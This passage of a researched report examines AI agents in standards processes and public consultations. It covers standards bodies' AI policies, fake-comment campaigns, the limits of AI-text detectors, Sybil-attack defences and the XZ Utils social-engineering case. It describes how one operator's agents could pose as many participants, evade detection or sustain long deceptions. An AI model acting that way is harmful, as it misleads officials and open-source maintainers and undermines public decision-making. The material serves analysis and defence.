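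Resnick also says that a proposal met with no objections but complete apathy has no useful consensus, because the people working on it must actively support it. In the 40-reviewer example, "no outstanding objection" would therefore fall short of rough consensus unless people who understood the release also thought it was good. Resnick offers these principles as advice rather than binding rules, and acknowledges that many IETF practices don't follow them.

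### The ISO and IEC guidance

Under version 2.0 of the guidance that IEC and ISO published in 2026, all experts and officers in their technical committees are not to use AI as a substitute for attendance, participation or any other decision-making in the development of a standard. They may use AI as an aid, depending on whether the tool is one they obtained themselves (an "individual tool", free or paid), one licensed by a national member, or one licensed centrally by ISO or IEC.

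| Use | Individual tools | National member's tools | ISO or IEC tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating or transcribing committee meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improving or translating emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing or formatting the text of a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
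| Translating a draft to aid understanding | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means the use may depend on the results of pilot projects and on later decisions. The differences between the columns mostly reflect concerns about confidentiality and copyright. An expert may ask a personal chatbot for background on a topic but may not paste a draft into it.

The table is only illustrative and has no row for writing comments or deciding how to vote. The ban on substitution clearly rules out an agent that votes by itself. It is less clear whether the ban covers an expert who uses an approved tool to find weaknesses in a draft, checks the results and submits the three that seem right. That expert has arguably still participated, because they judged each point. But a colleague who forwarded the whole list unread would submit similar-looking comments, and the guidance provides no way to tell the two apart.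 Participants are asked to report possible misuse, but the guidance sets no specific penalty.

### ESTA's ban

ESTA (2026), which writes standards for entertainment technology such as stage lighting and rigging, adopted a much stricter policy on 28 January 2026. Participants may not use AI to develop the content of a draft, form any part of an opinion they submit in a public review, or support a vote. The ban covers members of the voting body and anyone who submits a public comment. ESTA says consensus depends on human understanding and judgment, and believes that relying on AI undermines them.

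The policy prohibits more than AI-written comments. Its examples include submitting any part of a draft or published standard to an AI tool for any purpose, so a person who pastes a clause into a chatbot to have it explained breaks the rule even if they write their comment themselves. The policy's definition of AI includes any machine process that does what normally requires human intelligence, which seems broad enough to cover translation software.

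When ESTA suspects AI use, it asks the person for an explanation and checks the text with detection software for "AI fingerprints", patterns that it believes identify AI output. It irrevocably dismisses a public comment containing these patterns as non-responsive, and it also dismisses a vote if the reasons given for it contain them. The person can appeal, but a human participant could still lose their vote because of a detector's mistake.

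### Standards bodies without a settled rule

A panel at ANSI's legal forum in July discussed what a standards developer with no AI policy should do first (ANSI, 2026), which suggests that some still have none. ANSI's due-process requirements don't mention AI. The January 2025 edition lets any party with a direct and material interest state a position and its basis, have it considered, and appeal (ANSI, 2025). Each objector must receive a written answer with reasons. These rules depend on who the party is and what it argues, not on how it wrote the comment.

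IEEE SA's rule on AI in meetings lets an officer use an approved AI application to make a transcript for the minutes. Its ballot rules neither allow nor forbid AI-written comments, but they contain a safeguard that could apply to agents. When organisations vote as members, each representative must declare that their organisation isn't knowingly funding another participant to influence the result.

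The IETF is still debating the question. In February 2026, Nick Hilliard complained on its main mailing list that working groups were receiving badly thought-out emails that seemed to come from language models. Several participants wanted authors to disclose AI use in draft standards, and an IETF draft on authorship includes guidelines for disclosure. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) concludes that the community lacks shared norms for AI use in discussions and should develop guidelines. The document is a personal contribution, not IETF policy.

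A statement from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is more permissive. *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) treats AI use as a personal choice and holds each person responsible for what they produce. W3C's Advisory Board endorsed the statement, but W3C itself and its members did not.

### Must a committee answer an agent's correct objection?

Suppose a committee publishes a draft standard for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous requests. The scoring method counts a blank answer as a refusal, so a model that crashes would look safe. An operator has set up an agent to read public drafts and send in comments, and the agent correctly points out the fault. The operator never reads the comment, and no committee member takes it up.

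In Resnick's account, if somebody who isn't an active participant raises a substantive issue and then disappears, the chair can't claim rough consensus until the group has addressed it. Resnick was writing about people, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents. If an agent points out that a standard's scoring method is wrong, the committee must deal with the error, because the method is wrong whoever noticed it.

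At IEEE, whether an AI agent's comment counts depends on whose name it is submitted under. Any person may comment during a 60-day public review, and the committee must consider the comment and reply. The ballot rules would give the committee no obvious reason to ignore a comment sent from an account in the operator's name, but if the agent signed as itself, the committee could argue that no person had commented.

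ANSI's requirements pose a similar problem because they list organisations, companies, government agencies and individuals as examples of parties, and an agent is none of these. The agent's operator might have a material interest in the standard but hasn't taken a position on the scoring method. The committee would probably have to respond to the comment only if it treated the comment as the operator's own.

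ISO and IEC committees work through national members and the experts they appoint, so an independent agent has no standing to comment. If a national member checked an agent's objection and submitted it, the committee would have to handle it like any other comment from that member.

ESTA would dismiss the objection if it found signs of AI in the text. The error might then be hard for anyone to raise, because the policy also forbids participants from relying on AI results to support an opinion. A committee member who read the dismissed comment, confirmed the error and reported it could arguably be breaking that rule. A committee would probably fix such an obvious error anyway, but the policy makes no exception for objections that turn out to be right.

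This may also conflict with ESTA's obligations to ANSI, which accredits its standards programme. ANSI requires developers to consider participants' written objections and try to resolve them. If ESTA rejects an objection because AI was used, it hasn't addressed whether the objection is correct, even if it gives the objector that reason in writing. A person with a material interest in the standard would then have grounds to appeal.

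Even a human objector can't always get a fault corrected before publication. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the bodies that write European standards, adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards supporting the AI Act by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. Each draft would then go to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. If the result was positive and the bodies therefore skipped the final vote, they would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A correct objection to the scoring method, from a person or an agent, could therefore arrive on time and still not change the first published version.

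### What a ban protects

An affected party who objects to a draft points out a fault and also tells the committee what they would accept instead. IEEE SA asks members who vote against a draft to propose specific changes that would win their approval, and lets them say later whether they accept the committee's response. Resnick recommends asking participants whether they could live with a choice they dislike. An AI agent can answer that question, but its answer is not evidence of what somebody affected by the standard could live with unless the agent has consulted that person.

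Conversation also suffers when people leave it to AI. Farrell, who wrote the critical half of the paper with Feng, observes that people who use AI tools seldom ask others what they mean. The tool seems to pick an interpretation and respond as if it were certain. Readers then can't be confident that they are talking with the named sender, and Farrell thinks the only rational response is to treat the messages like spam.

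Bans also protect volunteers' time. If an operator's agents sent an IEEE committee 1,000 different comments and each took ten minutes to consider and answer, the work would take one person about 167 hours, or four weeks full-time. The rule that every comment deserves an answer depends on comments taking some effort to write. W3C's statement uses the term "second-hand burdening" for this kind of extra work.

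### What a ban costs

A ban like ESTA's discards true objections along with bad ones. This is a serious drawback for a safety standard, because anyone can check the scoring example and a missed error could affect every company that uses the test. The ISO and IEC approach loses fewer true objections, since an expert can check an AI tool's finding and submit it as their own judgment.

Bans are also hard to enforce. ESTA describes compliance as "inherently trust-based". In the IETF debate, John Levine predicted that the people whose drafts suffer most from AI would lie about using it, either because their English was too poor to understand the rules or because they had perverse incentives. If Levine is right, a ban would mainly remove comments from people who admit to using AI, who may well be the more careful users.

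Some participants would lose useful help. Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, uses an AI assistant to find relevant messages in several working groups, then reads the originals and decides what to think. The assistant drafts a reply in English, and Feng revises it, sometimes over several rounds, until it matches Feng's position. The drafts are often too tentative where Feng has a definite view. A small organisation could use AI in the same way to follow committees it lacks the staff to monitor. But one concern raised in the IETF discussion was that if committees come to expect such tools, people without the money or time to use them will face a new barrier.

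With Feng's method, the view still comes from the person, and Feng agrees that this would no longer be true if the person asked AI what position to take. A rule could make the same distinction, as the ISO and IEC guidance roughly does. But Farrell and Feng acknowledge that readers can't easily tell whether someone used AI to help with the writing or to replace their own thinking. A chair can ask the sender to explain the point in a live meeting, which is a better test than the style of an email, but it takes time and is harder on people who struggle with spoken English.

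Most of these drawbacks come from banning AI in comments. Barring agents from voting does much less harm, because a vote alone gives the committee no argument to check, and eligible operators can still vote themselves. An agent that has found a real fault can report it in a comment.

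## Can fake public support be told from real support?

A standards committee usually knows who its members are. A public consultation is open to almost anyone, and the officials who run it may know nothing about a respondent beyond a name and an email address. One operator can therefore send in thousands of comments that appear to come from thousands of people. This is a form of astroturfing, which means organised activity presented as the spontaneous support or opposition of many unconnected people. (AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, and these campaigns imitate a grassroots movement.)

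Investigators have exposed some enormous volumes of fake public support, and none of the best-documented cases required AI. Those cases left traces that a more careful operator with a language model could avoid, so past success in catching fakes is weak evidence that investigators will catch future ones.

### Why volume once carried information

Suppose that writing a letter about a proposed rule takes half an hour. People who hardly care won't bother, so 10,000 individually written letters, which would take 5,000 hours to write, show that many people cared. They don't show what the whole public thinks, since people with strong feelings write more often. A lobbying firm that paid writers $20 an hour would have to spend $100,000 to forge that many letters.

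The economist Joshua Gans makes the general point that when messages are hard to send, the ones people do send tend to be informative. A technology that makes messages easier to send helps honest and dishonest senders equally. Gans considers it a bigger problem that everyone stops trusting messages to be informative than that some people believe the dishonest ones.

*AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* (Narayanan, 2026) collects evidence on 50 kinds of message and application that take almost no effort to produce with AI, from public comments and petitions to pull requests. In one example, the time a company needed to draft a sales email fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. An operator who lets an agent write and send comments unattended spends even less time on each one.

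Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, before and after the arrival of an AI writing tool. According to Narayanan's summary, letters written with AI brought more callbacks, but employers could then learn less about an applicant from a tailored letter. Tailoring explained 64% less of the variation in callbacks, and employers gave more weight to applicants' previous work.

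The signal was already faint before the tool arrived, when tailoring explained only 0.028% of the variation, and the figure fell to 0.010% afterwards. The study is therefore better evidence that reducing the effort behind a signal weakens it than that employers lost much as a result. Officials may be worse off than employers, because they usually have no record of a member of the public to consult instead.

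The effort needed to respond to a consultation was falling long before language models, because campaigns gave their supporters a letter to sign or a button to press. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation, on plain packaging for tobacco, came from campaigns. A campaign response can come from a real person who agrees with every word, but sending it may take only seconds. Officials could still give more weight to letters in people's own words because these had evidently taken time to write, but language models can now produce similar letters with little effort.

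### Millions of stolen and invented names

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. It had received a record number of comments on the proposal, more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, the Associated Press reported (Arbel, 2021).

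Fake support came from both sides of the argument. The figures below are from the attorney general's report, as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* and HuffPost give them.

| Who sent the fake comments | Position | Number | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | For repeal | Over 8.5 million | Real people's, without their consent |
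| One 19-year-old student | Against repeal | 7.7 million | Generated by software |
| Unknown | Against repeal | 1.6 million | Generated by software |

The total therefore overstated public interest about fivefold, but it distorted the balance of opinion less because the two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments. One student, using software that predated today's language models, produced almost as many comments as an industry campaign.

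Some of the stolen names belonged to people who could not have commented. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the attorney general's report, which opens with a comment in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

It was harder to decide who was responsible. The broadband companies had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing, and three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. But according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. The findings appeared more than three years after the repeal, too late to help the FCC weigh the comments.

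### Automated answers to a UK consultation

In October 2023, the UK government began an eight-week consultation on phasing out tobacco sales and reducing vaping among young people. It received 118,756 responses. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), officials concluded that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of them, or 76%, so they analysed only the remaining 27,921.

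They identified the automated responses mainly by how the responses arrived. The data didn't match the path a person would take through the survey when filling it in by hand. Many responses were also duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a few IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the case in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using the government's reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes their paper as the first peer-reviewed evidence of its kind. According to Bot Mutiny's account, none of the 90,835 responses contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

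Removing the responses that officials did not consider genuine reversed the result. If every response had been counted, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the responses officials kept, 79.6% were in favour.

This is evidence of automation, but not of AI. *The Guardian* called the senders AI bots, though the paper doesn't specify what technology they used. The responses had no free text for a language model to write, and a short script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times.

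Maani and Gilmore also couldn't check the government's classification, because the government withheld the metadata and gave them only the content of the responses. Such uniform answers fit an automated campaign well, but in principle a campaign website that forwarded real supporters' answers through its own server could leave similar traces. Nothing in the published evidence suggests this happened, but the content alone can't rule it out. The researchers couldn't establish who was behind the responses either, although they thought the scale and uniformity pointed to a coordinated campaign.

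Even the corrected figure of 79.6% doesn't measure public opinion. People chose whether to respond, and those aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population. Some fakes may also remain among the 27,921, since officials removed only those they considered unambiguous.

### A counter that anyone could raise

On Regulations.gov, where many US federal agencies collect comments, people could inflate the total without inventing commenters. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people or organisations, and the site added that number to the displayed total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket (the public file on a proposed rule). The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

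Journalists relying on the same counter reported 500,000 comments on proposed changes to the rules for federal grants, although the public file contains only about 165,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and gave the count a clearer label six days later. It left the old totals in place, so in October the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

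Marcum and Haddad also looked for earlier misuse in a random sample of 300 proposed rules. For most rules, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. But a maintenance order for one model of aircraft, a type of document that usually attracts a handful of comments, had 656,575 received and four posted. They couldn't prove that anyone had inflated this total, but they couldn't think of another explanation. An agency may post a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so a large gap alone doesn't prove misuse.

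The question on the old form had a legitimate use, since one file can contain a petition with thousands of signatures. Such a petition presumably now counts as one submission. The new label accurately describes the figure as a number of submissions, which may be very different from the number of people who took part.

### What the totals can change

US federal agencies have little legal reason to count comments. They must consider what people submit and respond to the significant points, but Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require them to consider volume. One comment that identifies a real error therefore matters more than a million that only state opposition, because those give the agency almost nothing to answer.

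Comment totals can still influence a decision indirectly, because they attract news coverage and politicians may take them as a sign of public feeling. High totals also create work, and Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle comments in government, warn that they can obscure the few submissions with useful information. Agencies published an average of 279,000 comments a year on Regulations.gov between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year over the following decade. A few dockets with huge responses seem to account for much of the volume. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

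Local decisions may be easier to influence with fake comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several US communities receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy and in favour of fossil fuels. Campaigners in Ohio worry that agencies there will keep receiving comments in the names of people who didn't authorise them or don't exist, because regulators have done little to stop them. Where officials consider how much local opposition a project faces, a few dozen comments from invented residents could matter more than a million fake comments to a federal agency.

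An agency that judges comments by their substance rather than their number can still be misled by invented facts. Suppose a regulator proposes that AI developers must report safety incidents, and 300 small firms reply that complying would cost them $200,000 a year each. These comments are substantive, so the agency has to take them seriously. If one operator's AI agent made up the firms, the false evidence could change the rule.

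### Traces that give a campaign away

Matching text is the most familiar sign of a campaign. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of submissions from individual e-cigarette users to an Australian consultation contained wording from a template. The template came from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry.

Software can find such matches even after people edit the template. A common method splits each comment into overlapping runs of, for example, five words and measures the share of runs that two comments have in common. A 300-word letter contains 296 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters only five of them. Matching comments have a common source, but their senders may still be real people. Many of the Australians may have been vapers who agreed with the template. A language model can also rewrite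 the whole letter for each supposed sender, which leaves few runs to match.

Timing can expose an automated campaign even when its wording varies. *Attack of the bots* describes an online health survey that received 13 responses in about six months. After the link appeared on social media, more than 500 arrived in a single hour. Repeated wording also exposed these responses, since 24 participants gave the same answer to a question about how their time on certain apps made them feel.

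In another survey, about a hangar fire in California, the bots' written answers made sense, so the researchers couldn't use nonsense as a sign of automation the way earlier studies had. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* did, however, find sudden surges in responses, improbably fast completion and similar email addresses.

Real people can produce some of the same traces. Genuine responses may surge after a popular website mentions a consultation, and colleagues in one office may share an IP address. A patient operator can also spread fake submissions over several weeks and many IP addresses. In some cases, officials haven't recorded the information they would need to check. The Irish Times (2024) reported that after an Irish consultation on vaping, the department in charge said it could not identify any response as fraudulent because it had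 collected no identifying information.

Open-source projects can buy GitHub stars from fake accounts to look popular. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He et al., 2024) presents StarScout, a tool that searches for statistically unusual patterns of starring. Examining many accounts together can reveal signs of coordination that may be invisible in any one of them, such as hundreds of accounts starring the same obscure projects within a few days. Methods for recognising individual GitHub bots, which look at names or repeated comments, could miss such coordination.

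He and colleagues calculate that even if about 99% of the repositories StarScout flagged had really bought stars, about 180 would be false positives. Calling those projects frauds could damage their reputations. The researchers consider the tool good enough to study the problem but not to punish anyone. Taking down an account would usually require information that only GitHub has, such as IP addresses. Precision also doesn't measure how many fake stars the tool missed.

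Contacting the people named on comments is slower but directly checks whether they sent them. An attempt to reach Kenneth Langsam would soon have exposed the comment in his name. But many real people won't reply. Suppose officials contact 400 randomly chosen commenters, and 240 answer, of whom 60 say they never sent the comment. The share of fake comments is then between 15% (60 of 400), if everyone who didn't answer was genuine, and 55% (220 of 400), if everyone who didn't answer was invented. Even 15% would be a reason not to quote the total number of comments, and officials wouldn't have to accuse any particular person.

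Emailing commenters to confirm that they sent their comments works less well if the operator of the agents also controls the email addresses, since an agent can reply. Confirmation by phone or by letter to a home address is harder to fake, but it costs more, and the consultation has to ask for those details.

Published error rates for all these methods are scarce, partly because researchers can only measure errors against comments whose origin they know, and people who run fake campaigns rarely identify themselves afterwards. The UK health department hasn't disclosed its specific methods, so outsiders can't estimate how often it was wrong. An agency could get some idea of its error rate by submitting fake comments to a trial consultation and counting how many its staff catch, though real campaigns might be better disguised.

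### When a good detector flags the wrong people

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to use more predictable words than people do. Others are trained on examples of human and AI writing. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones in the company's own tests. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

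Those figures are old, and newer detectors may do much better, but any error rate applies only to the kind of text tested. That rate can change with the model that wrote the text, the length of the passage and how much somebody edited it. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human and machine writing apart.

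Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if AI-written comments are rare. Suppose AI wrote 5% of the 10,000 comments in a consultation, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 450 AI-written comments and 190 written by people, so about 30% of its accusations would be false.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 190 | 640 |
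| Not flagged | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

People wrote 190 of the 640 flagged comments, or about 30%. The false-alarm rate is only 2%, but it applies to a much larger group. In general, if b is the share of comments that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of human comments that it wrongly flags, then:

Human share of flagged comments = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

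With the same detector, the share of flagged comments that people wrote rises to 69% if AI wrote 1% of all comments and falls to 2% if AI wrote half of them. So officials can't tell how far to trust a flag without knowing roughly how common AI-written comments are, which is often what they wanted to learn from the detector. If AI wrote 5% of comments and the detector had the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 tool, people would have written 87% of the flagged comments.

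A second detector with the same error rates would solve most of this problem if it made its mistakes independently. Both detectors would then flag only about four human comments, along with 405 AI-written ones. But two detectors may well share errors, as AI reviewers do, because both could mistake the same formal style for a machine's. If people writing in a second language are more likely to use that style, their comments will be falsely flagged more often.

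The harm done by false alarms depends on how flagged comments are handled. If an official simply reads them more carefully, 190 false alarms add a few hours of work, but if the organisation discards them, as ESTA's policy requires, 190 people's views are ignored.

### An AI-written comment can be genuine

The 450 comments that the detector correctly flagged aren't necessarily fake either. A resident who asks a chatbot to turn a complaint into a clear letter still holds the view in the letter. The essay on Schneier on Security points out that rich and powerful people have long hired writers for this, and argues that technology that gives everyone the same help is a good thing. It criticizes lobbyists who use AI to write many letters and pass them off as the opinions of different people.

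Who wrote a comment and whether it expresses a real person's view are therefore different matters, as these examples show.

| | A real person chose to send this view | The supposed sender didn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | A resident has a chatbot draft a letter, then checks and sends it | An operator's agent writes letters from invented residents |
| AI didn't write the text | A resident writes a letter or signs a template | A marketing firm files a form letter in a stranger's name |

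An AI-text detector is meant to tell AI-written text from human-written text, but officials who want to know about public support need to tell real support from fake. Detectors would have been useless in all three large cases. The fake net-neutrality comments came before chatbots, the automated UK responses contained no text, and on Regulations.gov a user only had to type in a number.

Some comments are hard to classify as real or fake. The Irish Times reported an allegation that a vaping firm had used financial incentives to obtain submissions to the Irish consultation. A person who responds for a reward is real and chose to respond, but may not care about the policy. Telephoning that person would confirm only that they sent the comment.

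Asking respondents about their interests may help more. In the UK consultation, all respondents had to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 reported links. The government summarised their views but didn't consider them when it set the policy. It didn't ask about links to the vaping industry, although disposable vapes were the main target of the automated responses. Maani and Gilmore recommend that future consultations ask explicitly about conflicts of interest and screen more strongly for bots. Respondents may lie, but a false declaration at least gives investigators a specific claim to disprove.

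Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A government that mainly wants to know how many people support a policy could instead survey a representative sample. The organiser chooses whom to ask, so a bot operator can't add thousands of extra respondents. The consultation could then focus on collecting evidence and objections.

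In the 40-reviewer example, the 37 agents' reviews could be good, and they wouldn't be fake if the project said who ran the agents. Without that disclosure, readers could look for similar wording or bursts of activity, but agents built on the same model might write alike even if unconnected people ran them. GitHub could compare IP addresses and other account records that the project and its readers can't see.

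## Can one operator be kept from counting as many participants?

Repeated wording and bursts of activity expose some fake participants after they have taken part. A project could also try to stop one operator from getting many accounts. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early days of file-sharing networks. They call it a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. A Sybil identity is one of several accounts that a single party controls and presents as separate participants.

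### Douceur's result

Systems that run on strangers' computers often store copies of a file on several of them, so that one dishonest owner can't destroy it. That protection fails if a single owner holds all the copies under different names. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that when participants know each other only through messages, and no trusted authority vouches for their identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources.

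A participant without such an authority can test newcomers directly. The test must require something one owner couldn't do for two accounts, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. But owners have unequal resources. If the weakest honest participant can solve one puzzle in the time allowed, an owner with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 and pass as 50 participants. If the tests happen at different times, that owner can reuse the same computers for each one and pass as any number of participants.

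The alternative is to accept newcomers when existing participants vouch for them. If ten participants must vouch for each newcomer, ten dishonest participants can vouch for as many invented identities as they like, and so can a single participant with enough resources to pass as ten in the direct tests. If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, even a party with the weakest computer can show a different identity to each group of ten. Ten honest participants then vouch for each identity, so the party ends up with 100.

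Douceur concludes that such a system is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all are tested at the same time by one another, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unachievable at large scale. AI agents make equal resources even less realistic, since one operator can rent enough computing power to run thousands of agents, while a volunteer reviewer may have only a laptop and a few spare hours.

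The result rules out certainty without an authority, but a project may be satisfied with making extra identities expensive or limiting their influence.

### Making accounts expensive

The simplest defence is to require money or effort for each account. Websites have long asked visitors to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. According to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), people could be hired to solve them for as little as a dollar per thousand by 2010, and programs now pass them too.

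A fee works better against large campaigns than small ones. If each name had needed a $5 account, the student who sent 7.7 million comments on net neutrality would have owed $38.5 million. An operator who wanted 37 reviewing accounts would owe $185, a trivial sum for anyone with a real stake in a safety test. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) adds that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the most profitable abuse.

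Later accounts may also cost much less than the first. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines how much each additional identity costs when a system requires a resource for each. An operator who can use the same server, phone and AI subscription for all 37 accounts pays little for the last 36.

A project can instead give new accounts little influence until they have built up a record, but this also limits honest newcomers. A review of the field, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), cites Friedman and Resnick's finding that when new names are free, participants have to distrust every newcomer, which is inefficient. Waiting also takes little extra effort for an operator with many agents, because all the accounts can build their records at the same time.

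### Counting links instead of accounts

An operator can create a thousand accounts in an afternoon but may struggle to get a thousand real people to trust them. Several defences rely on this difference. They represent a network as a graph, in which each account is a point and each relationship, such as a friendship, is a link between two points. An operator can freely link its own accounts to one another, so the defences depend on the number of links between those accounts and honest ones.

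A random walk starts at one account, follows one of its links at random, and repeats this a fixed number of times. If honest accounts are well connected to one another and have few links to fake ones, a short walk from an honest account will usually stay among honest accounts. A ten-step walk has about a 5% chance of reaching a fake account if one in every 200 of the honest accounts' links leads to one, and about a 40% chance if one in 20 does.

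SybilGuard and SybilLimit use such walks to decide whether to accept an account. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains that SybilGuard uses one long walk from each account, while SybilLimit uses several shorter ones. In SybilGuard, the account doing the checking accepts the other account if their walks meet. SybilLimit compares only the last link of each walk.

The walks aren't fully random, because each account forwards every walk that arrives over a given link along the same next link. Walks that enter the honest part of the network over one dishonest link therefore all follow the same path, however many fake accounts started them. This limits how many fakes can be accepted per dishonest link. According to *Survey of Sybil Attacks in Social Networks* (2015), SybilGuard's limit grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of accounts in the network, while SybilLimit's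 grows only with the logarithm of that number. If a network grows from 10,000 accounts to a million, SybilGuard's limit rises more than tenfold and SybilLimit's by about half.

SybilRank sorts accounts from most to least trustworthy. It gives some trust to accounts known to be honest, then passes that trust along links for a small number of steps. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links, so that an account doesn't rank high just for having many links. Little trust reaches fake accounts in so few steps, so they tend to rank at the bottom. *SybilBelief* (2013) reports that SybilRank performed well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network.

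EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, uses participants' ratings of one another. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. If cⱼᵢ is the share that participant j gives to participant i, then i's score is:

tᵢ = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ

The scores add up to 1, and the sum gives more weight to ratings from participants with high scores. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for participants chosen in advance, and pᵢ is i's share of that fraction.

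A ring of fake accounts that rate only one another gets a score of zero if nobody outside trusts it. If outsiders pass it trust worth x, the ring's total score S satisfies S = (1 − a)(S + x), so S = x(1 − a)/a. With a at 0.2 and x at 0.01, the total is 0.04. Passing trust around gives the ring a score four times the trust it receives, but the total is the same whether it has 37 accounts or 37,000.

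Both ranking methods need trusted starting points. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the accounts are. An attacker could copy the honest network exactly using fake accounts, and a symmetric function would have to give the copies the same scores as the originals. In practice, somebody has to choose whom to trust first, which brings back a small authority.

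These methods fail when their assumptions are wrong. *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) found that SybilRank performs poorly when the list of known accounts contains mistakes. SybilGuard and SybilLimit are highly vulnerable if an attacker takes over well-connected accounts, according to *The Art of Social Bots* (2019). More fundamentally, *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that researchers haven't firmly established that it is hard for fake accounts to form links with real users. In open-source software, an agent could form such links by submitting useful changes.

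### How a contributor earned trust in XZ Utils

A patient attacker posed as several participants at XZ Utils, a compression project that many Linux systems rely on. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Russ Cox reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless change, then others. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining about delays in accepting Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might take on a bigger role.

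Kumar and Ens kept pressing Collin. He said he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that "the community desires more" and suggested handing over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By December 2022, 14 months after Tan's first change, Tan could add code directly, and The Intercept (2024) reported that nobody else had to approve it. Tan used that access in February 2024 to hide a backdoor in the software. A month later, more unfamiliar accounts urged Debian, a version of Linux, to adopt the new release, days before a developer exposed the attack.

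Many of these people's email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. Cox thinks these people were probably invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

The supporting characters took little effort to create, since each needed only an email address and a few messages, but Tan's reputation took more than a year of mostly useful work. A trust graph would have offered little protection, because Collin trusted Tan, and one link to the right person was enough. If one party was behind all the names, a rule of one account per person could have removed the complaints, but Tan would have remained.

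AI agents could reduce the effort needed to sustain a long deception. Adler and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that agents could run many such deceptions at once against open-source projects.

### Vouching for contributors

Many open projects now face a cruder problem: large numbers of careless AI-written pull requests. Some have responded by refusing all outside contributions, according to *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026). Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, notes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub has added an option to turn pull requests off.

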